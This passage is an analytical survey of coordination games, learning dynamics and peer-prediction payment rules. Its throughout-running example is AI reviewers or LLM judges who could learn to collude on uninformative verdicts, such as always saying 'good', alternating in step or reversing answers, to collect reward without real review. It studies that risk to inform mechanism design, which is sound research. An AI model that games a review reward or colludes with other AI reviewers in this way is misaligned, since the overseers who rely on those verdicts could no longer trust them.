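Some of the best-known evidence comes from the minimum-effort experiments in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). As Crawford describes the design, each person in a group of 14 to 16 chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without communicating. Each earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort. All seven outcomes in which everyone chooses the same level are equilibria. Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if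 everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 when another person chose 1 earned only $0.10.

In the first round, 31% of people chose effort level 7, as payoff dominance predicts, and only 2% chose 1, the level risk dominance predicts. The experimenters announced the lowest effort after each round, and the groups drifted down towards 1, the worst equilibrium for everyone. People who had chosen more than the minimum moved, on average, only part of the way down to it. But responses varied, and one person going below the minimum was enough to lower it. Risk dominance therefore predicted where the groups ended up well, but not their first choices.

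The drift depended on how the payments worked. When the same people played in random pairs, effort levels showed little or no trend. In a later experiment by the same researchers, pay depended on the median effort in groups of nine, so one cautious person could no longer lower everyone else's pay. Those groups settled at their starting median, which was usually below the best level. Crawford argues that a model in which people's uncertainty about each other fades fits these results better than one with constant errors. Once people can predict each other, the group stays at the equilibrium it has reached, even if a different one would prevail in the very long run.

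The researchers also got players to reach the best equilibrium by auctioning the nine places in the median game among 18 people. In all eight groups, the price rose so high that players could recover it only in the best equilibrium, which they reached within three to five rounds. By paying a high price, players seem to have shown each other that they expected to coordinate on high effort. In the reviewers' game, a similar auction could encourage collusion, since a reviewer who paid more than 0.68 per item for a place could recover the money only by colluding.

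Results from stag hunt experiments are less clear. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined data on 970 people from eight earlier studies and ran a new experiment. In the earlier studies, most people chose stag by the eighth round in the two treatments where stag was risk dominant. Where it wasn't, the share choosing stag ranged from 0% to 90%. In some treatments of the new experiment, only a minority chose the risk-dominant option.

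A better predictor was a player's tolerance, meaning the highest chance of the partner choosing hare at which stag was still worthwhile. As this tolerance rose, more people chose stag. By round eight of the earlier studies, crossing 50%, the point above which stag is risk dominant, had no detectable additional effect. On this evidence, the size of the tolerance is more informative than which equilibrium is risk dominant. Honest reviewers under the simple agreement rule can tolerate only a 26.5% chance of a partner who always says "good". Under correlated agreement with an effort cost of 0.05, they can tolerate 72%.

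Payoffs don't fully explain people's choices, though. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports an experiment in which only half of the participants chose the strategy favoured by both payoff dominance and risk dominance.

### Different learning rules, different equilibria

The number of errors needed to leave an equilibrium depends on how players learn. Suppose 100 hunters repeatedly meet in random pairs to play the stag hunt above. If they choose the best response to the current mix of strategies, it takes 26 simultaneous errors to leave the stag equilibrium and 76 to leave the hare equilibrium, so hare is stochastically stable.

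Now suppose the hunters instead copy whichever strategy earned more on average in the last round. If everyone is hunting hare and two hunters switch to stag by mistake, they may meet each other and earn 10 each, more than anyone else. The others then copy them. Leaving the stag equilibrium takes at least 17 errors, because a few hare hunters don't lower the stag hunters' average earnings enough to make hare more profitable. Imitation therefore favours stag, the payoff-dominant choice. *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* gives a condition under which this reverses in small populations. With these payoffs, hare is stochastically stable when there are fewer than six hunters, since a single hare hunter can then earn more than the average stag hunter.

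Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have begun to use such differences to choose the outcome. In *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024) combine a critic with an actor. The critic estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. The actor treats those values as the payoffs of a one-off game and applies a learning rule that theorists have already studied. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the method selects the same kind of equilibrium in a multi-step game as the learning rule does in a one-off game.

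One rule is *log-linear learning*. Players reconsider their actions one at a time and usually choose the best response, and the more reward an error would lose them, the less likely they are to make it. In two-strategy games like the stag hunt and the reviewers' game, this selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one players lose more by leaving. Another rule gives each player a mood. A contented player almost always repeats its last action, while a discontented one tries actions at random, and a high reward makes a player more likely to become contented. In the long run, this rule selects the actions with the highest total reward, even if they aren't an equilibrium.

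| Learning rule | Outcome in the stag hunt | Outcome in the reviewers' game |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with rare errors | Hare | Always "good" |
| Log-linear learning | Hare | Always "good" |
| Imitation in a large population | Stag | Always "good" |
| Moods | Stag | Always "good" |

These predictions are for the very long run, and in practice different learners can reach different equilibria. In the stag hunt simulations in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), most pairings of simulated humans and AI agents reached the stag equilibrium, but some, including pairs of two AI agents, settled on hare.

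Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study learners that explore less when they expect to earn more. The player with the lowest payoff is then the most likely to move play away from the current equilibrium, so learning favours equilibria where the lowest payoff is as high as possible. In a market, this can mean collusion between firms. A designer can shift the outcome in one player's favour by making that player more inclined to explore than the others.

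Much of this work aims to help agents reach equilibria that are good for them. Zhang and colleagues define the best equilibrium as the one with the highest total reward, which makes sense when the reward measures what the designer wants, as it might for a team of robots. But in the reviewers' game, the total is highest when both reviewers give the same constant answer. A learning rule that is better at finding the highest total reward would therefore be better at finding this useless equilibrium, unless the designer first changes the rewards.

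## From which starting points does learning reach honesty?

The long-run predictions of the previous section depend on rare errors, which may take longer to matter than any training run lasts. Over shorter periods, the outcome depends mostly on where learning starts. The standard model of this is *replicator dynamics*, from evolutionary biology. A strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average, and shrinks when the payoff is below average.

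Suppose a share *x* of a large pool of reviewers is honest and the rest always say "good". Honesty then earns 0.68*x* − 0.5 more than always saying "good". Honest reviewers count towards the average themselves, so they exceed it by only (1 − *x*) times that amount. The honest share therefore changes at the rate

*x*(1 − *x*)(0.68*x* − 0.5).

The honest share stays constant if everyone is honest, if nobody is, or if it is exactly 73.5%, the break-even share. At 70% honest, it changes at a rate of −0.005 per unit of time, and at 80% the rate is +0.007. The length of a unit depends on how fast the reviewers learn. A pool that starts at 70% takes about 12 units to fall to 50%, and less than 8 more to fall to 10%. One that starts at 80% takes 11 units to reach 90% and another 16 to reach 99%. Change is slow near the break-even share. A pool that starts at 73% takes 26 units to fall to 50%, so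 a designer who watched only early training could easily think that honesty was stable.

Pools that start near either end of the scale move to that end. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the usual test for this kind of stability. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, for every rival strategy, it does better against itself than the rival does against it, or the two tie and it does better against the rival than the rival does against itself. Every such strategy is an equilibrium, but many equilibria fail the test. In the reviewers' game, honesty and "always good" both pass.

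Under correlated agreement, "always good" is not stable, because honesty scores the same against a partner who always says "good" and higher against an honest one. Any honest share above zero therefore grows, although a pool that starts at 1% honest takes about 570 units of time to reach 50%. If 0.05 is deducted from the honest score for effort, "always good" becomes stable again, and honesty spreads only if its share starts above the break-even point of 28%.

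### Policy gradients

AI developers often train models with *policy-gradient* methods. In the simplest case, the model has a numerical score for each strategy, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the scores in the direction that raises the expected reward.

In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) work out the average path of this process for the prisoner's dilemma, but the same calculation works for other games with two actions. If *x* is the probability of the first action and *α* is the learning rate, *x* changes at a rate of 2*αx*²(1 − *x*)² times the first action's payoff minus the second's. Suppose two copies of one model review each item, and each is honest with probability *x*. The difference in payoff is again 0.68*x* − 0.5, so the dividing line is still 73.5%.

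Policy gradient differs from replicator dynamics only in speed. Its extra factor of *x*(1 − *x*) slows learning when the model almost always does the same thing. The factor slows a model that is honest 99% of the time 25 times as much as one that is honest half the time. The formula in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows where the extra factor comes from. Policy gradient changes the model's scores the way replicator dynamics changes probabilities, and turning the scores into probabilities then introduces the factor a second time. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, 2019) shows that ordinary policy gradient can adapt badly when conditions change, and proposes a one-line change to the algorithm that restores replicator dynamics.

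These are average paths. Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, which Russell and colleagues model by adding random noise, so a run that starts close to the dividing line could cross it by chance.

### Why the dividing line can move

If the two reviewers learn separately, a difference in how fast they learn can change the outcome. Each reviewer's incentives then depend on the other's current behavior, as in the two-player replicator equations in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018).

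Suppose one reviewer starts out honest 89% of the time and the other 50%. The first gains by becoming less honest because its partner is below 73.5%, while the second gains by becoming more honest because its partner is above 73.5%. The outcome depends on whether the first falls below 73.5% before the second rises above it. Under replicator dynamics it does, and both end up always saying "good". Under policy gradient the first reviewer changes more slowly, so the second crosses 73.5% first and both end up honest. If one reviewer starts at 50%, the other must start above about 90% for replicator dynamics to reach honesty, but only above 87% for policy gradient.

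With a third strategy, the outcome depends on how the dishonest reviewers split as well as on the honest share. Dishonest reviewers are a bigger threat when they all give the same answer. If half the pool is honest and half always says "good", honesty dies out. But if the dishonest half splits evenly between "always good" and "always bad", honest reviewers earn 0.59 and both dishonest groups earn 0.50, so honesty takes over.

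### Simulated peer grading

In *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (2016), Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes compared payment rules by the size of the honest equilibrium's basin of attraction. They used the online-course peer assessments described earlier to estimate, for each question, how common each level of quality was and how graders tended to perceive it. Most questions had three or four possible grades.

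The simulated graders could be honest, always give the same grade, grade one step too high or too low, or merge neighbouring grades. For each question and payment rule, the researchers tried 100 random starting mixes of these strategies and counted how many ended with everyone honest. They also examined simpler, invented cases, and used only these to test the Jurca–Faltings rule, which works only for two grades.

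| Payment rule | What it rewards | Basin of attraction of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Matching another grader | Small |
| Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's rule | Predicting another grader's report | Small |
| Jurca–Faltings rule | Matching all but one of several graders | Small |
| Logarithmic peer truth serum | Giving a grade that is more common for this item than overall | Large with unlimited graders per item, smaller with three |
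| Exact matching beyond chance | Giving the same grade more often than chance predicts | Everything in the two-grade cases, very variable with more grades |
| Correlated agreement | Giving grades that tend to occur together | Everything in the two-grade cases, consistently large with more grades |

In one invented case under output agreement, the graders were about as accurate as those in the reviewers' game. They could all end up giving the same grade even when at least half of them started out honest.

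How well the logarithmic rule works depends heavily on the number of graders per item. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between a grade's share among the item's other graders and its share in the whole population. A low count reduces this score more than an equally high count raises it, so chance variation among a few graders lowers the average score for honesty. There is no such variation when all graders give the same grade. Constant grading remained attractive even with 16 other graders per item, whereas online courses typically use three to five.

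In one three-grade case, graders often confused the lower two grades. Under exact matching beyond chance, they learned to merge those two grades from almost every starting mix of strategies. Correlated agreement pays the same for merging them as for honesty, and Shnayder and colleagues broke such ties by adding a tiny cost to the dishonest strategy. They argue that honesty is simpler when a grader has already read the work. This is plausible, but some of correlated agreement's advantage depends on that added cost.

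The simulations also leave out relabelling strategies, so they could not end with everyone reversing their grades. They treat the grades students actually gave as honest impressions, although the courses did not score students on their grading and some students put little thought into it.

### Attractors near the equilibria a rule removes

The Jurca–Faltings rule removes "always good" and "always bad" as equilibria, but Shnayder and colleagues found that learning still ended up very close to them. The earlier example with four reviewers shows why. In that example, a report earns 1 if exactly two of the other three agree with it, and a small payment of, say, 0.1 if it contradicts a unanimous group.

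If everyone always says "good", a dissenter earns 0.1 and the rest earn nothing, so "always bad" begins to spread. But each dissenter leaves some reviewers with two of their three colleagues saying "good", and those reviewers earn the full payment if they say "good" too. Once more than 3.3% of reviewers always say "bad", saying "good" pays better again. The pool settles at about 97% "always good" and 3% "always bad", and everyone earns 0.09, compared with about 0.33 if everyone were honest.

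A few honest reviewers cannot change this arrangement. In this pool, saying "bad" gets a high reward only when it is rare. Honest reviewers tend to say it about the same items, so they receive slightly less reward than everyone else and die out.

Coin tossing is an uninformative equilibrium under this rule, but it is less of a problem because learning moves away from it. As soon as slightly more than half of the reports are "good", saying "good" earns a higher reward, and the pool moves away from an even split. However, learning can settle close to another uninformative outcome, even though the rule stops that outcome from being an equilibrium.

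### Learners with no regret

Replicator dynamics is only one learning rule, and a designer would prefer a guarantee that covers many. One well-studied class is *no-regret* learning. A learner has no regret if, over time, its average reward is at least as high as the best fixed strategy would have earned against the partner's actual reports. Feng and colleagues prove that having no regret does not guarantee honesty. For any rule that rewards two reviewers according to their most recent reports, some no-regret learners never use their impressions.

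Regret does not rule out collusion because it is calculated with the partner's reports held fixed. In the version of correlated agreement that Feng and colleagues study, a reviewer gains 1 for matching the partner's verdict on the current item and loses 1 for matching the partner's verdict on the previous item. Two reviewers who alternate between "good" and "bad" in step, as in the odd-and-even scheme described earlier, earn 1 every round, while honest reviewers average 0.18. Against a partner who alternates, honesty, reversal and both constant answers would all average zero, so neither colluder has reason to regret alternating.

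Feng and colleagues prove convergence for a narrower class of learners, which they call reward-based. These learners keep a running total of what each strategy would have earned so far, and a fixed formula turns the totals into probabilities for the next choice. The formula has to treat the strategies alike, give a strategy with a higher total at least as much probability as one with a lower total, and give almost all the probability to a strategy whose lead is large enough. Multiplicative weights, a step-by-step counterpart of replicator dynamics, is one example. If impressions are positively correlated and there are two possible verdicts, two such learners eventually either both become honest or both reverse their verdicts.

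The proof first shows that constant answers can never build up a lead, because their totals stay between −1 and 1. When the partner says "good" about an item, always saying "good" gains 1, then loses 1 in the next round, when that verdict becomes the previous one. The totals for honesty and reversal always add up to zero, so it is enough to track each reviewer's total for honesty.

If one reviewer has a large positive total and the other a large negative one, the first is usually honest and the second usually reverses. On average, both lose from this, so their totals move back towards zero. From there, a run of luck can give both reviewers large totals of the same sign. The chance of such a run within a fixed number of rounds never falls below some positive level, so such a run eventually happens.

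After that, the process reinforces itself. A reviewer with a large lead for honesty is nearly always honest, which makes honesty the more rewarding choice for its partner. The partner's lead then grows, and it becomes more reliably honest, which has the same effect on the first reviewer. The larger the two leads are, the less likely bad luck is to ever undo them.

Two reviewers who both reverse their verdicts reinforce each other in the same way. Feng and colleagues also count this as "truthful convergence", because a designer with no outside information cannot tell it apart from honesty. In the reviewers' game, where good and bad impressions are equally common, learners that start with no preference are as likely to learn to reverse their verdicts as to report honestly.

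A reader found a problem with the original 2022 version of the theorem. The revised version also requires the chance of choosing another strategy to fall quickly enough as the leading strategy pulls ahead. Without this condition, the probability of choosing the leading strategy still approaches 1, but the reviewers may keep occasionally choosing others forever. The theorem also assumes that a learner finds out what every strategy would have earned, but a language model in reinforcement learning usually gets a reward only for the answers it gives.

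### When reviewers see more than they can report

So far, a reviewer's impression has been either good or bad. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, consider participants who form a finer judgment, such as a quality score, but can only report "high" or "low". The designer announces a threshold and asks participants to report "high" if their score is above it. Here, the honest equilibrium of output agreement can have no basin of attraction.

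In the main example, each score is the sum of the item's quality and the participant's own error, and both follow a standard bell curve centred on 0. Suppose the designer announces a threshold of 0.1. A participant whose score is 0.11 should report "high", but there is only a 48% chance that the partner's score is above 0.1, so "low" pays better. When people near the threshold switch to "low", the effective threshold rises, perhaps to 0.13, and those just above the new threshold have the same reason to switch. This continues until everyone always reports "low". If the threshold starts below 0, it falls until everyone always reports "high". A threshold of exactly 0 is an equilibrium, but any small deviation from it starts the same drift.

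Honesty is more robust with two impressions because an honest reviewer with an honest partner always has a 68% chance of matching, so a small number of dishonest partners does not change the best answer. With finer scores, some participants are always near the threshold and have almost no margin for dishonest partners.

Correlated agreement does much better in this example. Its uninformative equilibria are unstable, and learning leads to a threshold of 0 from any finite starting threshold. But the designer cannot choose a different threshold, and a threshold of 0 means that half of all reports are "high". If AI reviewers were supposed to reject only the worst 5% of code, this model predicts that they would drift towards rejecting half of it.

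The result depends on how the scores are distributed. In a lopsided distribution, the stable threshold moves towards the longer tail. If the scores form two well-separated clusters, even output agreement can have a stable threshold between them, because the scores then work much like two distinct impressions.

Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for more grades than the designer needs and merging them afterwards. In the bell-curve example, with four grades and a version of correlated agreement that counts neighbouring grades as matching, the thresholds settle at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The designer can use any of the three as the pass mark, so that about 70%, 50% or 30% of items would pass.

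### Peer elicitation games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies peer prediction to language models that learn from repeated rewards. One model answers questions, and three others judge whether each answer is correct. For each pair of judges, the scheme counts the four possible combinations of verdicts. It multiplies the two counts of agreement (both "correct" and both "incorrect") and subtracts the product of the two counts of disagreement. It does this for two separate batches of questions and rewards the judges with the product of the two results. A judge that always gives the same verdict gets no reward, because each multiplication then includes a zero.

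The judges gradually adjust their probabilities of each verdict to earn more, while the models' weights stay fixed. After ten rounds, the judges' majority vote was right on 70.7% of questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the figures were 22.5% and 18.1%.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the judges' policies converge to a unique equilibrium, in which all of them are honest. The proof makes strong assumptions:

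- The judges stay close to a truthful reference policy. This is similar to using a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as a model moves away from its starting behaviour.
- Near that policy, each judge's payoff is concave, meaning that it curves downwards, and the gradients satisfy a strict monotonicity condition that allows only one equilibrium.
- Each judge uses the same strategy for every question, and the questions are statistically alike.
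- The judges' errors are independent of each other once the correct answer is fixed. This is doubtful in the experiment, since two of the three judges derive from Qwen models.

The full game has other equilibria, including the usual uninformative ones. A judge that reverses its verdicts loses nothing, even if its partners are honest, because reversing changes the sign of the result for both batches and leaves their product the same. This makes reversal harder to prevent than under correlated agreement. The equilibrium can be unique only if the judges cannot move far enough to reach the others, so the theorem provides little information about judges that start far from honesty.

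The concavity assumption also fails in the reviewers' game. Let *a* be the probability that a reviewer honestly reports a good impression, and *b* the probability that it honestly reports a bad one. Under this payment rule, its average pay is proportional to (*a* + *b* − 1)², which curves upwards. But learning can still reach honesty, as long as the partner's reports are informative. If *a* + *b* starts above 1, increasing either probability raises the reviewer's pay, so it moves towards honesty, while a reviewer that starts below 1 moves towards always reporting the opposite of its impression. The direction depends on each reviewer's own starting point, so one can become honest while the other learns to reverse its reports, and both earn the maximum.

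Finer impressions cause the same difficulty here. Frongillo and colleagues find that in the bell-curve example, this payment rule has the same single stable threshold as correlated agreement. Judges that learned under it would drift towards calling half the answers correct, however many actually were.

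## Is honesty a focal point for people and for language models?

Players often settle on an equilibrium by doing what seems obvious, without comparing payoffs or learning from experience. A *focal point* is an option that people converge on without communicating because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. All 100 matching pairs are equilibria with the same payoff, so neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance favors any one of them. People still tend to converge on numbers such as 1, 50 or 100.

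Changing the labels on the options leaves the payoffs the same but can change which option stands out. An option can stand out because it is the only one with some property, the only one without it, the middle one or the most extreme. This helps players coordinate only if they notice the same things. Two players trying to pick the same number will fail if one thinks 1 is the obvious choice and the other thinks 100 is.

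### Why the truth might stand out

The payoffs in the reviewers' game favour neither constant answer. If each reviewer picked one at random, they would match half the time and earn 0.5 on average, whereas two honest reviewers earn 0.68. So honesty is the better way to coordinate when neither constant answer stands out. Reversing every verdict would work equally well, but honest reviewers use the words in their ordinary sense.

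Honesty's advantage grows with the number of possible answers. Two reviewers who each picked one of ten constant answers at random would match only 10% of the time, whereas honest reviewers could still use the code as a common reference point.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed their payment rule so that raters wouldn't need to calculate anything. A rater who trusts the formula and expects the others to be honest can report what she saw. In the 2005 version, they argued that honesty was likely to be a focal point, because raters have few chances to communicate and may have ethical reasons to prefer the truth.

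### The trick-or-treat experiment

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested this conjecture. They recruited 3,533 online workers, including those in a pilot, and 1,988 of them played in the main experiment. The workers read a story about children collecting sweets from one of two equally likely houses. At one house, 20% of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears. At the other, 70% are M&M's. Each child secretly receives one sweet at random and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each child based on what that child and the others claim.

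In the first two treatments, groups of three played 20 rounds, and the clown compared each claim with that of one other player.

| Player's claim | Other player's claim | Payment in treatment 1 | Payment in treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M&M's | M&M's | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| M&M's | Gummy bears | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gummy bears | M&M's | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gummy bears | Gummy bears | 1.20 | 1.50 |

Honest players in treatment 1 would average 0.91 per round, but players who always claimed the same sweet would earn 1.50 or 1.20, depending on the sweet. In treatment 2, honest players would average 0.98, and those who always claimed the same sweet would earn 1.50, whichever sweet it was.

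The next two treatments used groups of four and the Jurca–Faltings approach of comparing each claim with all the others. Treatment 3 lasted 20 rounds and treatment 4 lasted 30.

| Other players claiming M&M's | Treatment 3: claim M&M's | Treatment 3: claim gummy bears | Treatment 4: claim M&M's | Treatment 4: claim gummy bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
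| 2 of 3 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In treatment 3, players are no longer in equilibrium if they all claim the same kind of sweet, but they are if three always claim one kind and the fourth always claims the other. In treatment 4, the constant claims are equilibria but pay only 0.15, compared with 0.50 for honesty. In a fifth treatment, people played alone for 20 rounds and received 0.90 per round whatever they claimed.

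A single claim doesn't reveal a player's strategy, since someone who received M&M's and says so may be honest or may always claim M&M's. Gao and colleagues therefore used a *hidden Markov model*, a statistical model that infers an unobserved state from a sequence of observations. The states were four strategies, each defined by the probability of claiming M&M's after receiving each type of sweet. The researchers used the data to estimate these probabilities and how often players switched strategy, then worked out each player's most likely sequence of strategies. Most of the estimated strategies were close to honesty or to always making the same claim. The model doesn't account for players switching in response to each other, but a simpler method that compared claims directly with each equilibrium gave almost the same results.

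| Treatment | Players using the honest strategy | Groups reaching the honest equilibrium | Groups reaching an uninformative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% at the start, about 15% throughout | About 5% | 46% always claimed M&M's |
| 2 | 32% at the start | Under 4% | 36% always claimed gummy bears |
| 3 | 20% throughout | None | About 11% claimed at random, under 5% split three to one |
| 4 | 16% throughout | None | Under 2% always claimed M&M's |
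| 5, flat payment | Two-thirds throughout | Not applicable | Not applicable |

In treatment 1, a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to doing so. Payoffs can explain much of this. In a mix of honest players and players who always claim M&M's, the honest players earn more only if they make up at least 79% of the group, and far fewer players were honest at the start.

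Treatment 2 is a better test of what stands out, because the two constant claims pay the same. Players clearly favoured gummy bears, and some said in a survey afterwards that they had noticed these were more common. Gummy bears make up 55% of the sweets, so honest players claim them slightly more often, which can move the group towards always claiming them. The break-even share of honest players is 85% against always claiming gummy bears and 75% against always claiming M&M's.

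In treatment 3, more than half of the players used a nearly random strategy, claiming to have M&M's 54% of the time when they did and 42% when they didn't. Removing the obvious bad equilibria made coordination harder without making people more honest.

Treatment 4 is weak evidence that people ignore honesty when it is the better-paid equilibrium, because the payments gave players little reason to move towards it. If the other three players make random claims, a player who always claims M&M's earns 0.63 and an honest player earns 0.52. Even if the other three are honest, always claiming M&M's earns only about 0.01 less than honesty. By the end, 26% of players were always claiming M&M's. Players averaged 0.57 per round, more than they would have earned if everyone had been honest.

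### Was the test fair to honesty?

The experiment weakened both reasons Miller and colleagues had given for expecting honesty. Players couldn't send messages, but they stayed in the same groups and saw a summary of the others' past claims, so they could learn to coordinate. Gao and colleagues also wrote the instructions to present misreporting as perfectly acceptable, using the neutral phrase "making a claim" and stressing that the clown could not check anyone's sweets. They did this because online workers often expect punishment for misbehaviour, but it removed much of the ethical pressure to be honest.

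Kong and colleagues add that reporting a sweet takes almost no effort and that a real surveyor would encourage people to tell the truth. Gao and colleagues accept the point about effort. They suggest that honesty was the easiest choice with a flat payment, and that peer prediction may work better when honesty takes much more effort than strategic behaviour.

The fifth treatment shows that many people report honestly when they have nothing to gain from doing otherwise. Players in that treatment received a flat payment and were also alone, so it doesn't show whether the payments or the presence of other players made people less honest in the other treatments.

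### Counting devices in a photograph

Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) found much better results with a more realistic task in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*. They asked online workers to count the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones in a photograph of a crowd. The correct answer was 34. Some workers were also told that, according to earlier data, such images showed 60 devices on average, a false hint that gave them an obvious number to coordinate on.

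The researchers compared several payment schemes, each worth about five cents in expectation. One paid a bonus for coming within one of another worker's count. Another, the Peer Truth Serum, pays more for matching on an answer that seemed unlikely beforehand. In theory, its bonus is inversely proportional to how common the answer is. In the experiment, workers earned one cent for a match near the current average and six cents for a match elsewhere.

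| Payment | Error in the average count without a hint | Error with the hint of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | 1.07 | 5.63 |
| Bonus for matching another worker | 0.35 | 3.34 |
| Peer Truth Serum | Not tested | 0.80 |

With the false hint, the Peer Truth Serum reduced the error by about 85% compared with a flat payment. Its advantage over the simple matching bonus was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

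The result for the matching bonus is the most relevant to focal points. Workers could have earned the bonus by all answering 60 without counting anything, which would have put the average out by 26. The average was out by only 3.34. The photograph seems to have been a stronger reference point than the published number when people did the task once and could not see each other's answers. However, these are errors in the average, so individual mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

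Faltings and colleagues object that Gao and colleagues studied a repeated game rather than a task requiring real effort, so their experiment was unlike most crowd work. This is a fair defence of peer prediction for people who do a task once, but it is less reassuring for AI training, where models are rewarded over many rounds and can learn what earns reward.

People sometimes settle on default answers even in ordinary use. Players of the ESP image-labelling game learned to enter very common labels because these were easier to match. The designers responded by making some common labels "taboo words" that earned no points. The Peer Truth Serum has a similar weakness, since workers would do well if they all agreed on one very unlikely answer. Faltings and colleagues think this would usually be difficult to arrange, though easier if only one answer were very unlikely.

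### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Kong and colleagues use "focal" to mean roughly "payoff dominant", a property that doesn't depend on labels. To make honesty focal in this sense, they use a graph that shows the most a participant could expect to earn under each belief about the other reports.

Suppose a reviewer thinks another reviewer will say "good" with probability *p*. Under peer prediction with a proper scoring rule, the expected pay for saying "good" and the expected pay for saying "bad" are both straight lines when plotted against *p*. The best available expected pay is the higher of the two lines at each *p*, so its graph has a single bend. In an equilibrium, every reviewer earns this best expected pay. Honest reviewers have one of two values of *p*, depending on their impression, so their average pay is a weighted average of the graph's heights at those two points. If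 everyone always says "good", *p* is 1, and pay is the height at the right-hand end.

Changing the scoring rule changes the slopes of the lines and the position of the bend. Kong and colleagues use this to make honesty pay more than any other informative equilibrium, including those where people are honest about one impression and sometimes lie about the other. They also find the rule that maximizes the difference. But a graph of this shape is always highest at one of its ends, so at least one constant answer still pays more than honesty. Preventing this requires a further change to the payments.

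The reviewers' game shows how such a change can work. Suppose each of five reviewers earns 1 for matching a randomly chosen colleague but loses 0.6 whenever the other four all give the same verdict. A reviewer's own verdict doesn't affect this penalty, so the best response to anything the others do stays the same, but the payoffs in each equilibrium change.

| What all five reviewers do | Pay for matching | Chance of the fine | Average pay |
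|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.68 | 41% | 0.43 |
| Always say "good" | 1 | 100% | 0.40 |
| Toss coins | 0.50 | 12.5% | 0.425 |

The fine has to be between about 0.54 and 0.63. Below that range constant answers pay more than honesty, and above it coin tossing does. The fine doesn't change any best response, so the break-even share stays at 73.5%, and a pool that starts below it would still drift towards always saying "good". Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium can help participants who discuss the options and choose an equilibrium together, but it may do nothing for those who learn by trial and error.

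### Coordination between language models

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 language models on questions from an earlier study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. There were 14 questions for each city, with around 50 human participants. In one version people picked an option, in another they guessed what a partner would pick, and in a third they tried to match their partner's choice. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

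The researchers measured coordination by taking the probability that two randomly chosen answers match and multiplying it by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement scores 5 when there are five options.

| City and task | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
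| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

These scores compare models within a family. When the researchers pooled Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss models, people did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions that involved a partner. Models from the same family agree more because their answers are less varied.

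The models' biggest advantage over people was in simply picking an option. People followed their own tastes and often disagreed, while models often gave matching answers without trying to. Two AI reviewers could therefore give the same uninformative answer without either reasoning about what the other will say.

The models' failures to coordinate show which options are salient to them. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, which didn't help them coordinate because the order varied. Asked which prize to win, people overwhelmingly chose money, but models most often chose chocolate. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000, while models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

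More reasoning did not improve coordination. GPT-oss-120B often wrote increasingly elaborate justifications but still chose the first option. Prompts made more difference. When told to answer as someone from Nottingham, nearly all the models chose Saturday night on a question about times of the week, and their score rose to 4.74 out of 5. When told to choose the option most unlike the others, the models chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States.

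People and models can each coordinate well among themselves but fail to coordinate with each other. When the researchers mixed GPT-oss-120B's answers with people's answers on the coordination task, the score was 0.54 lower in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham than for people alone.

The models did better in a bargaining game on a nine-by-nine board. Two players separately decide who should get each of several disks. If they agree, the player they chose gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. A disk's distance from the players has no effect on the payoffs, but giving each disk to the nearer player is an obvious rule, and GPT-oss-120B behaved much like an agent programmed to follow it. A model paired with human choices earned about 61 points combined, compared with 51 for two people. The larger GPT-oss model did better than the smaller one, but more reasoning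 again made little difference.

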